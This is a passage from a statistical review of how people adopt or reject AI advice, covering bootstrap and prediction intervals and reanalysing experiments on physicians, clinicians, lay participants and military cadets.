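MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call resampling whole studies the pairs cluster bootstrap, where a cluster is any group of observations that may resemble each other. In a two-level variant, the analyst also resamples participants within each drawn study, keeping all of each participant's trials together.

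### Six studies and five intervals

Suppose six studies each have 1,000 trials with correct contrary advice, and their correct-advice adoption rates are 0.20, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.47 and 0.62. The mean is 0.38. The second row of the table also assumes that each study has 50 participants, whose individual adoption rates have a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Source of variation | Standard error | 95% interval |
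|---|---|---|
| Trials, as if all were independent | 0.006 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Participants, in the same six studies | 0.014 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| Whole studies, by resampling | 0.055 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Whole studies, by a t interval | 0.061 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| The rate in a seventh study | 0.161 | about 0 to 0.79 |

The first interval is far too narrow for any statement about studies in general. If all six studies shared a true rate of 38% and every trial were independent, the observed rates would typically differ from 38% by about 1.5 percentage points, but they range from 20% to 62%. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, with M trials per study and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same study, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1) × ρ times the variance that assumes independence. In the example, ρ is only about 0.09, but with 1,000 trials per study the factor is over 90. The 6,000 trials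 therefore give about as much information about the average as 64 independent ones. Ten times as many trials per study would shrink the first interval by two-thirds but leave the study-level intervals almost unchanged.

With only six studies, a computer can go through all 6⁶ = 46,656 possible draws instead of sampling them at random. This gives a percentile interval of 0.28 to 0.49. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval, 0.27 to 0.49. Redrawing participants as well raises the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.057. Part of that increase is double counting, as the six observed rates already differ a little because of who happened to take part.

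The t interval is wider than the resampling interval for two reasons. First, the bootstrap divides the sum of squared deviations of the six rates from their mean by six, while an unbiased estimate of the variance divides by five. This makes the bootstrap's standard error too small by a factor of √(5/6), or 0.91. Second, the bootstrap's percentile interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, as if the standard error were known exactly. With six studies the standard error is a rough estimate, so the t interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, based on the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Together, these differences make the resampling interval about 70% as wide as the t interval.

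The same procedure can help with planning, through a kind of what-if calculation that Hesterberg describes. Drawing 24 studies from the six in each resample halves the bootstrap standard error to 0.028. This is roughly the standard error to expect from 24 studies with the same spread, but it isn't valid for the six that exist.

### A prediction interval for the seventh study

The first four intervals are for the average over studies. A hospital predicting its own staff's behaviour is like a seventh study, with its own rate. Its prediction interval must allow for both the spread of rates between studies (standard deviation 0.149) and the uncertainty of the average (standard error 0.061). The combined standard error is √(0.149² + 0.061²) = 0.161. Multiplying by 2.57 gives 0.41, so the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.79. An adoption rate can't be negative. Doing the same calculation on the log-odds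 scale and converting back keeps the limits between 0 and 1, and gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.78.

More studies would make this interval only somewhat narrower. With hundreds of studies and the same spread, the estimate of the average would be almost exact, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.09 to 0.67. The hospital could narrow it further only by knowing why the studies differ.

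Prediction intervals also need correcting when there are few studies. Statisticians judge them by coverage, the share of repeated simulations in which the interval contains the true value. The widely used Higgins-Thompson-Spiegelhalter interval treats an estimate of the variance between studies as the true value. According to *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018), this interval's validity depends on having many studies. The bootstrap alternative proposed in that paper had coverage close to the intended level in simulations. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for both intervals, reports that the older one's coverage can be too low when there are few studies or when they differ only slightly.

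*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) simulated meta-analyses of five or ten studies, with between-study variances from 0.01 to 0.20. Conventional prediction intervals had coverage substantially below 95%. Nagashima's method also fell somewhat short in small samples. The paper's new method came close to 95%, though its intervals were slightly too wide in some settings. An analyst with six reliance studies should therefore treat the width of a conventional prediction interval as a minimum.

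### When there are too few studies

Percentile intervals perform badly in small samples, even when the values follow a bell curve, and Hesterberg calculates their error rates. Here the sample size is the number of studies, and the last column is calculated from those error rates.

| Studies | Bootstrap standard error, relative to the usual one | 1.96 relative to the t multiplier | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
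|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% |

For six studies, the same calculation gives a coverage of about 87%, so the interval of 0.28 to 0.49 would miss the true average at more than twice its nominal rate.

Resampling can also fail when one study dominates. Suppose the study with a rate of 0.62 had 10,000 trials instead of 1,000, and the analyst weighted every trial equally. The pooled rate would be 0.52. A third of the draws would omit the large study and give rates around 0.33. Draws that included it once would give about 0.52, and those that included it twice about 0.57. The interval would mostly reflect how many times each draw included the large study. MacKinnon and colleagues advise looking at the distribution of the estimates, because one with several peaks probably does not resemble the true distribution.

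Even with many studies, uncertainty estimates can be unreliable if one study holds much of the data. In an extreme simulation that MacKinnon and colleagues cite, one cluster held half of all observations. Tests with the most common cluster-robust standard errors should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time, but the rate rose as the number of clusters grew, approaching 50% with 201 clusters. Real data can be this uneven when companies are grouped by state of incorporation, because about half of all American incorporations are in Delaware. In a meta-analysis, giving each study a similar weight avoids much of the problem.

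A third difficulty is that a domain may have only one study. If only one of the six studies concerns skin cancer, it is missing from (5/6)⁶, or 33%, of the draws, and a model with a separate skin-cancer coefficient can't estimate that coefficient in those draws. In the rest, the estimate comes from one or more copies of the same study, so it hardly changes. The resulting interval would be too narrow for a domain with only one study.

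Drawing separately within each domain would keep the skin-cancer study in every draw, but it would understate the uncertainty even more. Hesterberg describes a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, or subgroup, where the bootstrap standard error would have been √(1/2) times the correct size. With one study in each domain, every draw would contain the same studies, so the bootstrap standard error would be zero.

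### Corrections and the evidence for them

The simplest correction is to use the t interval. For coefficients without a convenient formula, Hesterberg recommends an expanded percentile interval, which takes more extreme percentiles of the same bootstrap distribution. With six studies, it uses roughly the 0.24th and 99.76th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, which gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.55 in the example. Coverage was much better with this method in Hesterberg's simulations, though still poor with five values.

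The bootstrap-t interval performed best overall. For each draw, the computer divides the difference between the new and original estimates by that draw's standard error, and the percentiles of these ratios replace the multipliers from the t table. The method did extremely well with bell-shaped data, even in very small samples. But for a strongly skewed population, it needed about 100 values before the error rate on each side was within 10% of its target, and the ordinary t interval needed about 5,000. No pool of reliance experiments with trial records is close to that size.

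The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every study in every sample. The analyst starts with a hypothesis, such as an average adoption rate of 0.25, and calculates how far each observation lies from the value the hypothesis predicts. The analyst then tosses a coin for each study to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its deviations. Repeating the tosses many times produces many artificial datasets, and the analyst checks how often they depart from the hypothesis as strongly as the real data do. The confidence interval contains all the hypothetical values that this test does not reject.

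This method avoids two weaknesses of redrawing studies, because study sizes stay fixed and no domain disappears. MacKinnon and colleagues find it generally more accurate in simulations and recommend it for nearly all linear regressions with clustered data. An analyst fitting a logistic model of adoption may still have to redraw studies, though MacKinnon and colleagues caution that little is known about how well this works in small samples.

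Six studies allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. If the analyst counts the real data as one of the 64, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, because reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result. The 95% interval in the example is then 0.20 to 0.62, the entire range of the observed rates. With five studies the smallest p-value would be 6.3%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a remedy by Webb, which replaces the coin toss with a choice among six multipliers and so allows 46,656 patterns. *Fisher transformation based Confidence Intervals of Correlations in Fixed- and Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2020) applies a wild bootstrap to published summary results, in this case correlations. When there are few studies, it increases the variance of the random multipliers, by a third or two-thirds for six studies.

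None of these methods works well for a feature that only one study has, because the pool contains too little information about that feature for any correction to help. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, only the headlines experiment used a generative language model. An analyst might add a variable for language models to see whether people rely on them differently. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the usual cluster-robust standard error for such a variable can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild cluster bootstrap errs in the opposite direction and may almost never find an effect.

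Estimating differences between kinds of study takes more data than estimating an average. Cluster-robust standard errors allow for correlation among results from the same study without requiring a model of that correlation. However, Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression*, note that even the best existing versions can produce too many false positives when there are few studies, and they propose two new ones. *robumeta* (2015) summarises earlier simulations in which intervals for an average had adequate coverage with as few as ten studies, but intervals for a slope reached the intended coverage only with more than 40. In a reliance model, a slope might be the effect of task difficulty or type of AI, the sort of effect an analyst would want to use for a new domain.

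Another option is a hierarchical model, which lets the coefficient vary between studies. A domain with one study stays in the model, and its estimate moves towards the overall average if its data are noisy. But six studies give little information about the spread between studies. In the example, the estimated standard deviation is 0.149, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.36, assuming a normal distribution. A Bayesian model also needs a prior distribution for the spread, and with so few studies the choice of prior can change the result considerably. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) tested 11 supposedly uninformative priors in simulations because there was no definitive evidence on how well Bayesian prediction intervals performed.

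A hierarchical model also can't separate differences between domains from differences between studies of the same domain if each domain has only one study, because the same six estimates then reflect both kinds of variation.

### Ten datasets from eight publications

Berger and colleagues study a confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. They estimate that it beats AI advice by 4.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. Across the ten datasets, the advantage ranges from 0.3 to 6.7 points, and its unweighted average is 3.4, which is below the interval.

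Datasets with more cases have more influence on the published figure because of how Berger and colleagues calculated it. For each case, such as one video or one offender profile, they averaged accuracy over participants. They then fitted a model that lets overall accuracy vary between datasets and between cases, but assumes the tree has the same advantage in all of them. Weighting the ten estimates by their numbers of cases gives 4.5 points, almost exactly the published figure. More than half of that weight belongs to the rearrest experiment, where the advantage was 5.8 points. Without that experiment, the same weighting gives 2.9 points.

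The interval of 3.73 to 5.27 thus allows for variation between cases within these ten datasets, but not for different participants, even though the same ten expert endoscopists judged all 504 colonoscopy videos. It also doesn't allow the advantage to differ between datasets. The model behind the adoption rates of 34% and 20% has the same structure, so its intervals omit the same sources of variation. If each dataset counts equally, a t interval for the tree's average advantage runs from 1.9 to 4.8 points. The tree still does better on average, but its advantage in another set of experiments is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

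Even this calculation assumes that the ten datasets are independent, but they come from only eight publications. One supplied both colonoscopy groups, and another supplied the beer and book reviews. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that results can be related through their errors or their true effects. The two colonoscopy groups may have related errors because they watched the same videos with the same classifier. The two review experiments may have similar true effects because they used the same design and interface. The tree's advantage was below average in both pairs.

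If an analyst draws publications and keeps both datasets whenever one of these two publications is drawn, the bootstrap standard error for the plain average rises from about 0.6 to 0.7 points. The analyst could instead average within each publication first and weight publications equally, but this also changes the estimate, from 3.4 to 3.9. *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) fits the model as if all results were independent and then corrects the standard errors for dependence within studies or samples, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

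For predictions about a new domain, the best unit to resample may be larger still. The two skin-cancer datasets come from different publications, but both concern images of skin lesions and used dermatologists. Merging them leaves seven domains. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a placebo regression that can check the choice of unit. The analyst invents a meaningless feature, assigns it at random to whole domains and tests whether it affects reliance. Over many repetitions, a sound method should find an effect about 5% of the time. A much higher rate suggests that the chosen unit is too small.

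### A physician study with a language model

Resampling participants is more appropriate when the question concerns a single experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. After first answering a question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system in which the language model Llama-4 Scout answers using passages retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

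| Situation | Decisions | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 64.3% adopted the advice | 56.9% to 71.4% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 35.4% gave up the right answer | 21.6% to 49.0% |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.74 and a c very close to zero, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 from the averages of the ten older datasets. The physicians distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better than participants in the older datasets did, and they showed no general reluctance to accept advice. However, the experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the corrections may have come from reconsidering rather than from CORA.

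Physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought its citations supported its answer. They adopted 77% of correct advice when they judged that at least one passage supported the answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. They also gave up 15 of 23 right answers when wrong advice seemed to have support, but only 2 of 25 when it did not. This suggests that two studies of the same language model could find very different adoption rates if only one displayed sources. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference, because physicians rated the citations themselves.

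Chanda and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 10,000 samples of 46 physicians, with replacement, from the original 46. This was the right precaution, but the intervals are almost the same if every decision is treated as independent: 57% to 71% for correct advice and 22% to 49% for wrong advice. Each physician contributed fewer than four decisions to the correct-advice rate and about one to the wrong-advice rate, so the resampling had few repeated decisions to account for.

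The resampling did not redraw the questions. Three physicians answered most of them, so one persuasive wrong answer could have misled physicians in several of the 48 decisions. MacKinnon and colleagues give a formula for such overlapping groups. It adds the variance calculated by physician to the variance calculated by question, then subtracts the variance calculated for each combination of physician and question to avoid counting it twice.

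The intervals also apply to only one language model, interface and specialty. If true adoption rates varied between studies as much as in the six-study example, a similar experiment elsewhere could easily produce a correct-advice adoption rate 20 percentage points away from 64%. Resampling physicians would not reveal this variation, because all 46 took part in the same study.

### Problems that resampling cannot repair

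Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the studies already collected. If journals publish only experiments with high adoption rates, every sample reflects that selection, and the interval centres on too high a value. Vaccaro and colleagues' correction for missing studies found none, but they acknowledge that it can't fully establish that none are missing. They add that the large differences between experiments limit what the pooled estimates imply for any particular application.

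Resampling also reproduces faults that many studies share. Drawing the ten pooled datasets in different combinations cannot remove the upward bias from setting negative adoption rates to zero in four of them. Resampling also cannot remove the bias that arises if nearly all experiments use small payments and short sessions, and people behave differently after months of using an AI at work.

A prediction interval assumes that the new study comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That may not hold for hiring or lending, which none of the ten datasets covers. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with known right answers and cases that participants can judge quickly, so the domains studied are not a random sample of those where people use AI advice. Leaving out one study at a time and predicting it from the others tests a coefficient only on the domains researchers chose, but a hospital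 or bank may need it in domains where experiments are hardest to run.

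## Experiments that compare domains or groups of users with one method

The share of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice ranged from 20% in the ten pooled datasets to 74% in one of the film experiments. These experiments differ in many ways besides subject matter. When a different team studies each domain, subject matter and design change together, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

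Running one protocol in several domains removes many of these differences, and having the same people do every task also removes differences between participants. The tasks still differ in difficulty, in familiarity and usually in the AI's accuracy, so such an experiment is better at showing that reliance differs between two tasks than at showing why.

### Heart disease and football

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, asked 216 people in the United Kingdom to judge 20 patients and 20 football matches. Participants used facts such as age and blood pressure to decide whether each patient had cardiovascular disease, and statistics such as shots and corners to decide whether the home team had won each match. They gave a first answer, saw a classifier's recommendation only if it contradicted that answer, and could then switch. In both tasks they earned £0.20 for each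 correct answer, got no feedback and did not know how accurate the classifier was.

The study mainly tested whether people rely more on a model if experts helped choose its inputs. Participants preferred such models when they had a choice, but did not follow the models' advice significantly more often. How often they followed advice depended much more on the domain than on whether experts had helped.

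| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 63% | 46% |
| Trials with contrary advice | 1,157 | 1,512 |
| Contrary advice that was correct | 53% | 69% |
| Switch rate | 54% | 38% |
| Correct-advice adoption rate | 54% | 38% |
| Wrong-advice adoption rate | 54% | 37% |

The last two rows are calculated from the switch rates and the accuracy of the final answers. On trials with contrary advice, that accuracy was 50.0% for heart disease and 45.6% for football. People followed the classifier more often in the medical task, although its contrary advice was right less often there. They could not tell its correct advice from its mistakes in either task.

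In signal detection terms, discrimination (d′) was about zero in both domains, but response bias (c) was −0.10 for heart disease and 0.32 for football. A researcher who had run only the football task would have correctly predicted discrimination in the heart disease task but underestimated adoption of AI advice by about 16 percentage points.

Combining the two tasks produces adoption rates of 44% for correct advice and 46% for wrong advice, which makes it look as if people slightly preferred wrong advice. This is a real example of the distortion caused by pooling trials without separating the studies.

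Each domain had one task, one classifier and 20 cases, so the experiment can't confirm whether lay people defer to software on medical questions and trust their own judgement on football.

### Four medical specialties

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares four medical studies by the same research group. The paper gives totals of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the samples it lists add up to 314 people. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, presents a related analysis that treats the endoscopy study as three tasks.

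Their "deference" is the switch rate. They do not report adoption rates, but these can be estimated from their two measures of bias. Automation bias is roughly the logarithm of the odds that clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice instead of keeping it. For bleeding lesions in the bowel, it is −1.6, which corresponds to odds of about 0.20, or an adoption rate of 17% for wrong advice. The rate for correct advice can be estimated from self-anchoring bias in a similar way.

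| Task | Clinicians | Cases | Switch rate | Adoption of correct advice | Adoption of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 120 | 13% | about 14% | about 11% |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 12 | 44% | about 79% | about 12% |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 21 | 20 | 32% | about 45% | about 18% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 274 in all three | 30 | 30% | about 40% | about 17% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 274 in all three | 30 | 26% | about 33% | about 15% |
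| Endoscopy, colitis | 274 in all three | 30 | 27% | about 31% | about 23% |

The conversion is approximate because the published measures use all trials in their denominators. In every row, however, the published switch rate lies between the two estimated adoption rates, as it should.

Adoption of correct advice varies far more than adoption of wrong advice. The published uncertainty in the bias measures implies an adoption rate for correct advice of 8% to 23% on knee scans and 57% to 91% on spinal X-rays, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The endoscopy results are close to the averages from the ten pooled datasets (34% and 20%).

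All the studies asked for a diagnosis before and after the advice, but they showed the advice differently, so differences between specialties could come from the displays. The radiologists saw heat maps on half of the knee scans, while the orthopaedists saw one on every X-ray. The ECG readers received written explanations, 40% of which a cardiologist had deliberately made wrong or not fully relevant. In the endoscopy study, the AI marked suspicious areas when clinicians watched the video a second time.

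The clinicians' skill relative to the AI explains some of the pattern. Without the AI, the radiologists were correct about 79% of the time, close to their simulated AI's 80%, so on average they had little to gain from deferring to it. But the orthopaedists switched most often, even though their AI was less accurate than the average participant. Expertise also mattered within one specialty, where novices changed about a quarter of their ECG readings after seeing the AI's diagnosis and experts changed fewer than a tenth.

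Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible and that clinicians' failure to use correct advice was the larger problem. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. They call automation bias negligible because its logarithm was negative in every study, but a negative logarithm means only that clinicians gave up fewer than half of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them. Clinicians adopted wrong advice at rates of 11% to 23%, which a hospital would be unlikely to consider negligible.

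Across the six tasks, Cabitza and colleagues estimate an average switch rate of 28% (95% interval 22% to 33%). The intervals for the individual tasks are too narrow. The published interval for spinal X-rays is 39% to 50%, but seven doctors each read 12 images, which gives only 84 readings. Even if all 84 were independent and came with contrary advice, the interval would be 33% to 55%. Treating the six switch rates as six separate studies gives a prediction interval of about 1% to 57% for a seventh task.

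Another difficulty is that the two analyses report different values for what both call "appropriate reliance" in the ECG study. Campagner and colleagues give 0.52, and Cabitza and colleagues give 0.17. The score counts some cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed, but only if the clinician's confidence then moved in the right direction. The ECG study apparently did not record confidence, so the two analyses may have handled those cases differently.

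### Spreading trust and transferring coefficients

People who use the same AI for several tasks may carry their trust from one to the next. This can happen even when a coefficient estimated on one task doesn't apply to the other. For example, an assistant's bad travel plans may make someone doubt its grammar corrections, but that person may still accept far more of its advice on grammar than on travel. Lawyers and radiologists who have never used the same AI could also happen to have the same adoption rate, without any trust carrying over.

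*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 Americans used what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, which produced 7,200 choices. They chose before seeing the AI's answer, so the choices measure delegation and not adoption of contrary advice. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The experimenters scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks.

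Participants who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next with a belief about three points higher (a slope of 0.296). Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs from task to task. However, someone who generally expects AI to work well will report high beliefs in every task, even if one task has no effect on the next. When Biswas and colleagues compared beliefs only within each participant, the slope fell to 0.041 (standard error 0.050).

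That lower estimate may be too low. Each participant supplies only two transitions between tasks, and a high starting belief in the second task also tends to raise the final belief in that task, which is the predictor for the third. This pushes the estimated slope down.

The random task order allows a better test of whether trust spreads between tasks, and it did so only slightly. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy in the previous task raised the starting belief in the next by 0.088 points. Coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task would therefore raise it by about five points. Based on the relationship between belief and delegation in the same experiment, this would increase delegation by only about two percentage points.

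Whether the coefficient transferred is a question about the relationship between belief and delegation within each task.

| Task | Slope (log-odds over the full belief scale) | Rise in the odds of delegating for ten more points of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2.10 | 23% |
| Travel | 1.42 | 15% |
| Pictures | 1.18 | 12% |

Applying the slope estimated on grammar to the picture task would overstate the effect of belief by almost a factor of two. At the same level of belief, the odds of delegating were about 2.2 times as high for travel as for grammar, and 3.2 times as high for pictures. Measuring people's beliefs about the AI is therefore not enough to predict how often they delegate in another task. The experiment does not show whether the subject matter caused these differences, because every participant had the least accurate AI on grammar and the most accurate on pictures.

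An earlier experiment varied the AI's accuracy separately from the task. In Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, 611 people played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. They received a simple rule for one crop and had to work out their own for the other, which was much harder. They could delegate each prediction to an AI system. Depending on the group, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one of them.

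Erlei and colleagues found that the AI's errors on one crop affected delegation on the other, so participants did not judge each task separately. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, participants delegated the easy crop less, although its predictions there were as good as before. They could become more willing to delegate the hard crop after errors on the easy one, which a general loss of trust would not explain.

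This kind of spread can also stop a coefficient from transferring. Suppose an experiment measures how often a hospital's doctors adopt advice from a tool that only reads X-rays. That rate may not apply when the same hospital gets its X-ray readings from an assistant that also drafts letters, because doctors who notice mistakes in the letters may rely on the readings differently.

### Fifteen rates from fifty people

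*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studies whether people rely on language models more in some subjects than in others when the models sound equally confident. Participants saw a question and the words an AI used to introduce its answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. They could rely on the hidden answer or look the question up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and got no points for choosing to look the question up. The scores did not affect their pay.

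Fifty people took part in the comparison of subject areas, which had 18 questions per area. Participants did not give a first answer of their own, so the table shows how often they relied on an AI answer they couldn't see, rather than an adoption rate.

| Subject | Strong wording ("I'm certain it's") | Moderate wording ("I believe it's") | Weak wording ("It could be") |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
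| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Changing the wording from strong to weak lowered reliance by 77 percentage points on average. With the same wording, reliance differed between two subjects by only 4.6 points on average. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 points.

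In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tested whether the differences between subjects in the table were distinguishable from zero. Each wording allows ten comparisons between pairs of subjects, or 30 in all. Because the original study did not release individual answers, they treated the decisions as independent, with 200 decisions per rate for strong or weak wording and 500 per rate for moderate wording. Only eight of the 30 differences were distinguishable from zero, all of them between mathematics or algebra and one of the other three subjects.

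The count rises to ten with a different approximation for the intervals, and to 14 assuming a correlation of 0.3 between answers by the same person. The correlation raises the count because people who rely on AI a lot tend to do so in every subject, and comparing subjects within the same person removes these differences between people.

Wang and Hu also asked language models to play the participants, since simulated users would be a cheap way to measure reliance in new domains. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of them frontier models. The following table shows the average error in predicting the difference between two subjects.

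| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Best simulated users (Mistral Small) | 8.3 |
| Assuming that subjects do not differ | 4.6 |
| A second study with 50 people | 3.5 |

Assuming no differences was more accurate than using any of the simulated users. The human study is noisy. Even an exact repeat with new participants would misestimate the differences by an expected 3.5 points (last row), and the differences average only 4.6 points.

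The human study also leaves some doubt about what causes a difference between subjects. Its "law" agent answered only law questions, so people may have reacted to the label or to those 18 questions. Wang and Hu separated the two effects in simulated users by pairing every question with every label. With strong wording, Mistral Small relied on the answer 13.3 points more often when the label matched the question's subject. They report no comparable experiment with people.

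An experiment needs about 1,570 independent decisions in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between rates near 50%. Comparing wrong-advice adoption rates takes even more decisions, because only trials with a right first answer and wrong advice count. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% requires about 1,090 such trials in each domain. These trials made up 13% of all cases in the ten pooled datasets, so a typical experiment would need about 8,400 decisions per domain.

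Kornowicz and Thommes had 4,320 decisions per domain, which was more than enough to detect a gap of 16 points. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a gap of five points, so finding no significant difference would not justify using one coefficient for both domains. Recruiting more people also would not make up for having only 18 questions per domain.

### Cadets and the public

The same approach can compare groups of users. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point a task that members of the public in nine countries had already done. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

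Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to the AI's wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

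These figures are not the rates at which people adopted wrong advice, because the denominator seems to include trials in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant. The public's figure comes from 1,592 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560). In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and half of the advice was wrong, the public would have received wrong advice after a correct first answer in 26% of trials, and the cadets in 38.5%. The adoption rates would then be about 35% for the public (9.0 ÷ 26) and 10% for the cadets (3.9 ÷ 38.5), so the gap is probably wider than the published figures suggest.

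Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI make people better judges of when to follow its advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets' greater skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. The public's 52% is close to chance on a task with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject a recommendation. The public also took part in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release could have affected them, while the cadets took part in 2025.

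The groups also responded differently to information about the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. An estimate of how much this information affects reliance would therefore not have transferred between the groups, even though they did the same task.

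### Confidence in the first answer

Differences in confidence could explain part of the variation across tasks and groups. In the small reasoning experiment described earlier, adoption of contrary advice fell from 81.8% at the lowest confidence level to 35.9% at the highest.

Suppose people responded to advice in exactly this way in every domain. In a domain where 70% of first answers had the lowest confidence and 30% the highest, the overall adoption rate would be 68%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 50%. The overall rate from one domain would not correctly predict the rate in the other, but a model that included confidence would predict both correctly.

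Other experiments also found that more confident people relied less on AI. Kornowicz and Thommes asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each extra point lowered the chance of switching by 0.49 percentage points. Over the whole scale, this amounts to about 49 percentage points, close to the 46-point drop in the reasoning experiment. The match may be partly coincidence, because the confidence scales differ and the reasoning experiment was small. In the knee MRI study, when the AI gave no heat map, the less confident radiologists switched to its answer in 10% of all readings and the more confident ones in 4%. Biswas and colleagues found that confident people delegated less than less confident people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy.

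None of these experiments assigned people to be more or less confident. People are usually less confident on harder questions, and they may follow advice on those questions for other reasons too.

Confidence also doesn't explain the clearest domain difference in these experiments. Kornowicz and Thommes found that participants were 16 percentage points more likely to switch in the medical task than in the football task, and adjusting for confidence raised the difference to 18 points. Beliefs about what AI is good at might explain it, since Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people responded more often to advice with an AI label on tasks where they expected AI to do well. Kornowicz and Thommes measured general attitudes to AI but did not ask participants whether they expected it to be better at recognising heart disease than at working out who had won a football match.

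## How reliance changes within one domain

If the adoption rate in one domain would have been different a month later or with better-paid participants, a single measurement of it is a poor guide to the rate in another domain. Experiments that keep the task the same and vary other conditions show how stable these rates are.

### Repeated use

A doctor may treat a diagnostic tool's 500th recommendation differently from its first. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, each comparing outcomes at the same moment under two histories of use.

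Suppose doctors who have never had the tool get their 50th case right 70% of the time. Those who receive it for the first time on that case score 80%, those who have had it all along score 74%, and those who lose it after 49 cases score 66%.

| Effect | Comparison on the 50th case | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Tool for the first time, against never | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Tool on all 50 cases, against the first time | 74 − 80 = −6 |
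| Global | Tool on all 50 cases, against never | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | Tool on 49 cases and then removed, against never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the global effect of +4 would make the tool look mildly useful, when it starts out very useful and doctors get worse at using it. Doctors might be deferring to it too readily or ignoring it out of annoyance, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The two adoption rates would also help, because growing deference raises both and growing neglect lowers both.

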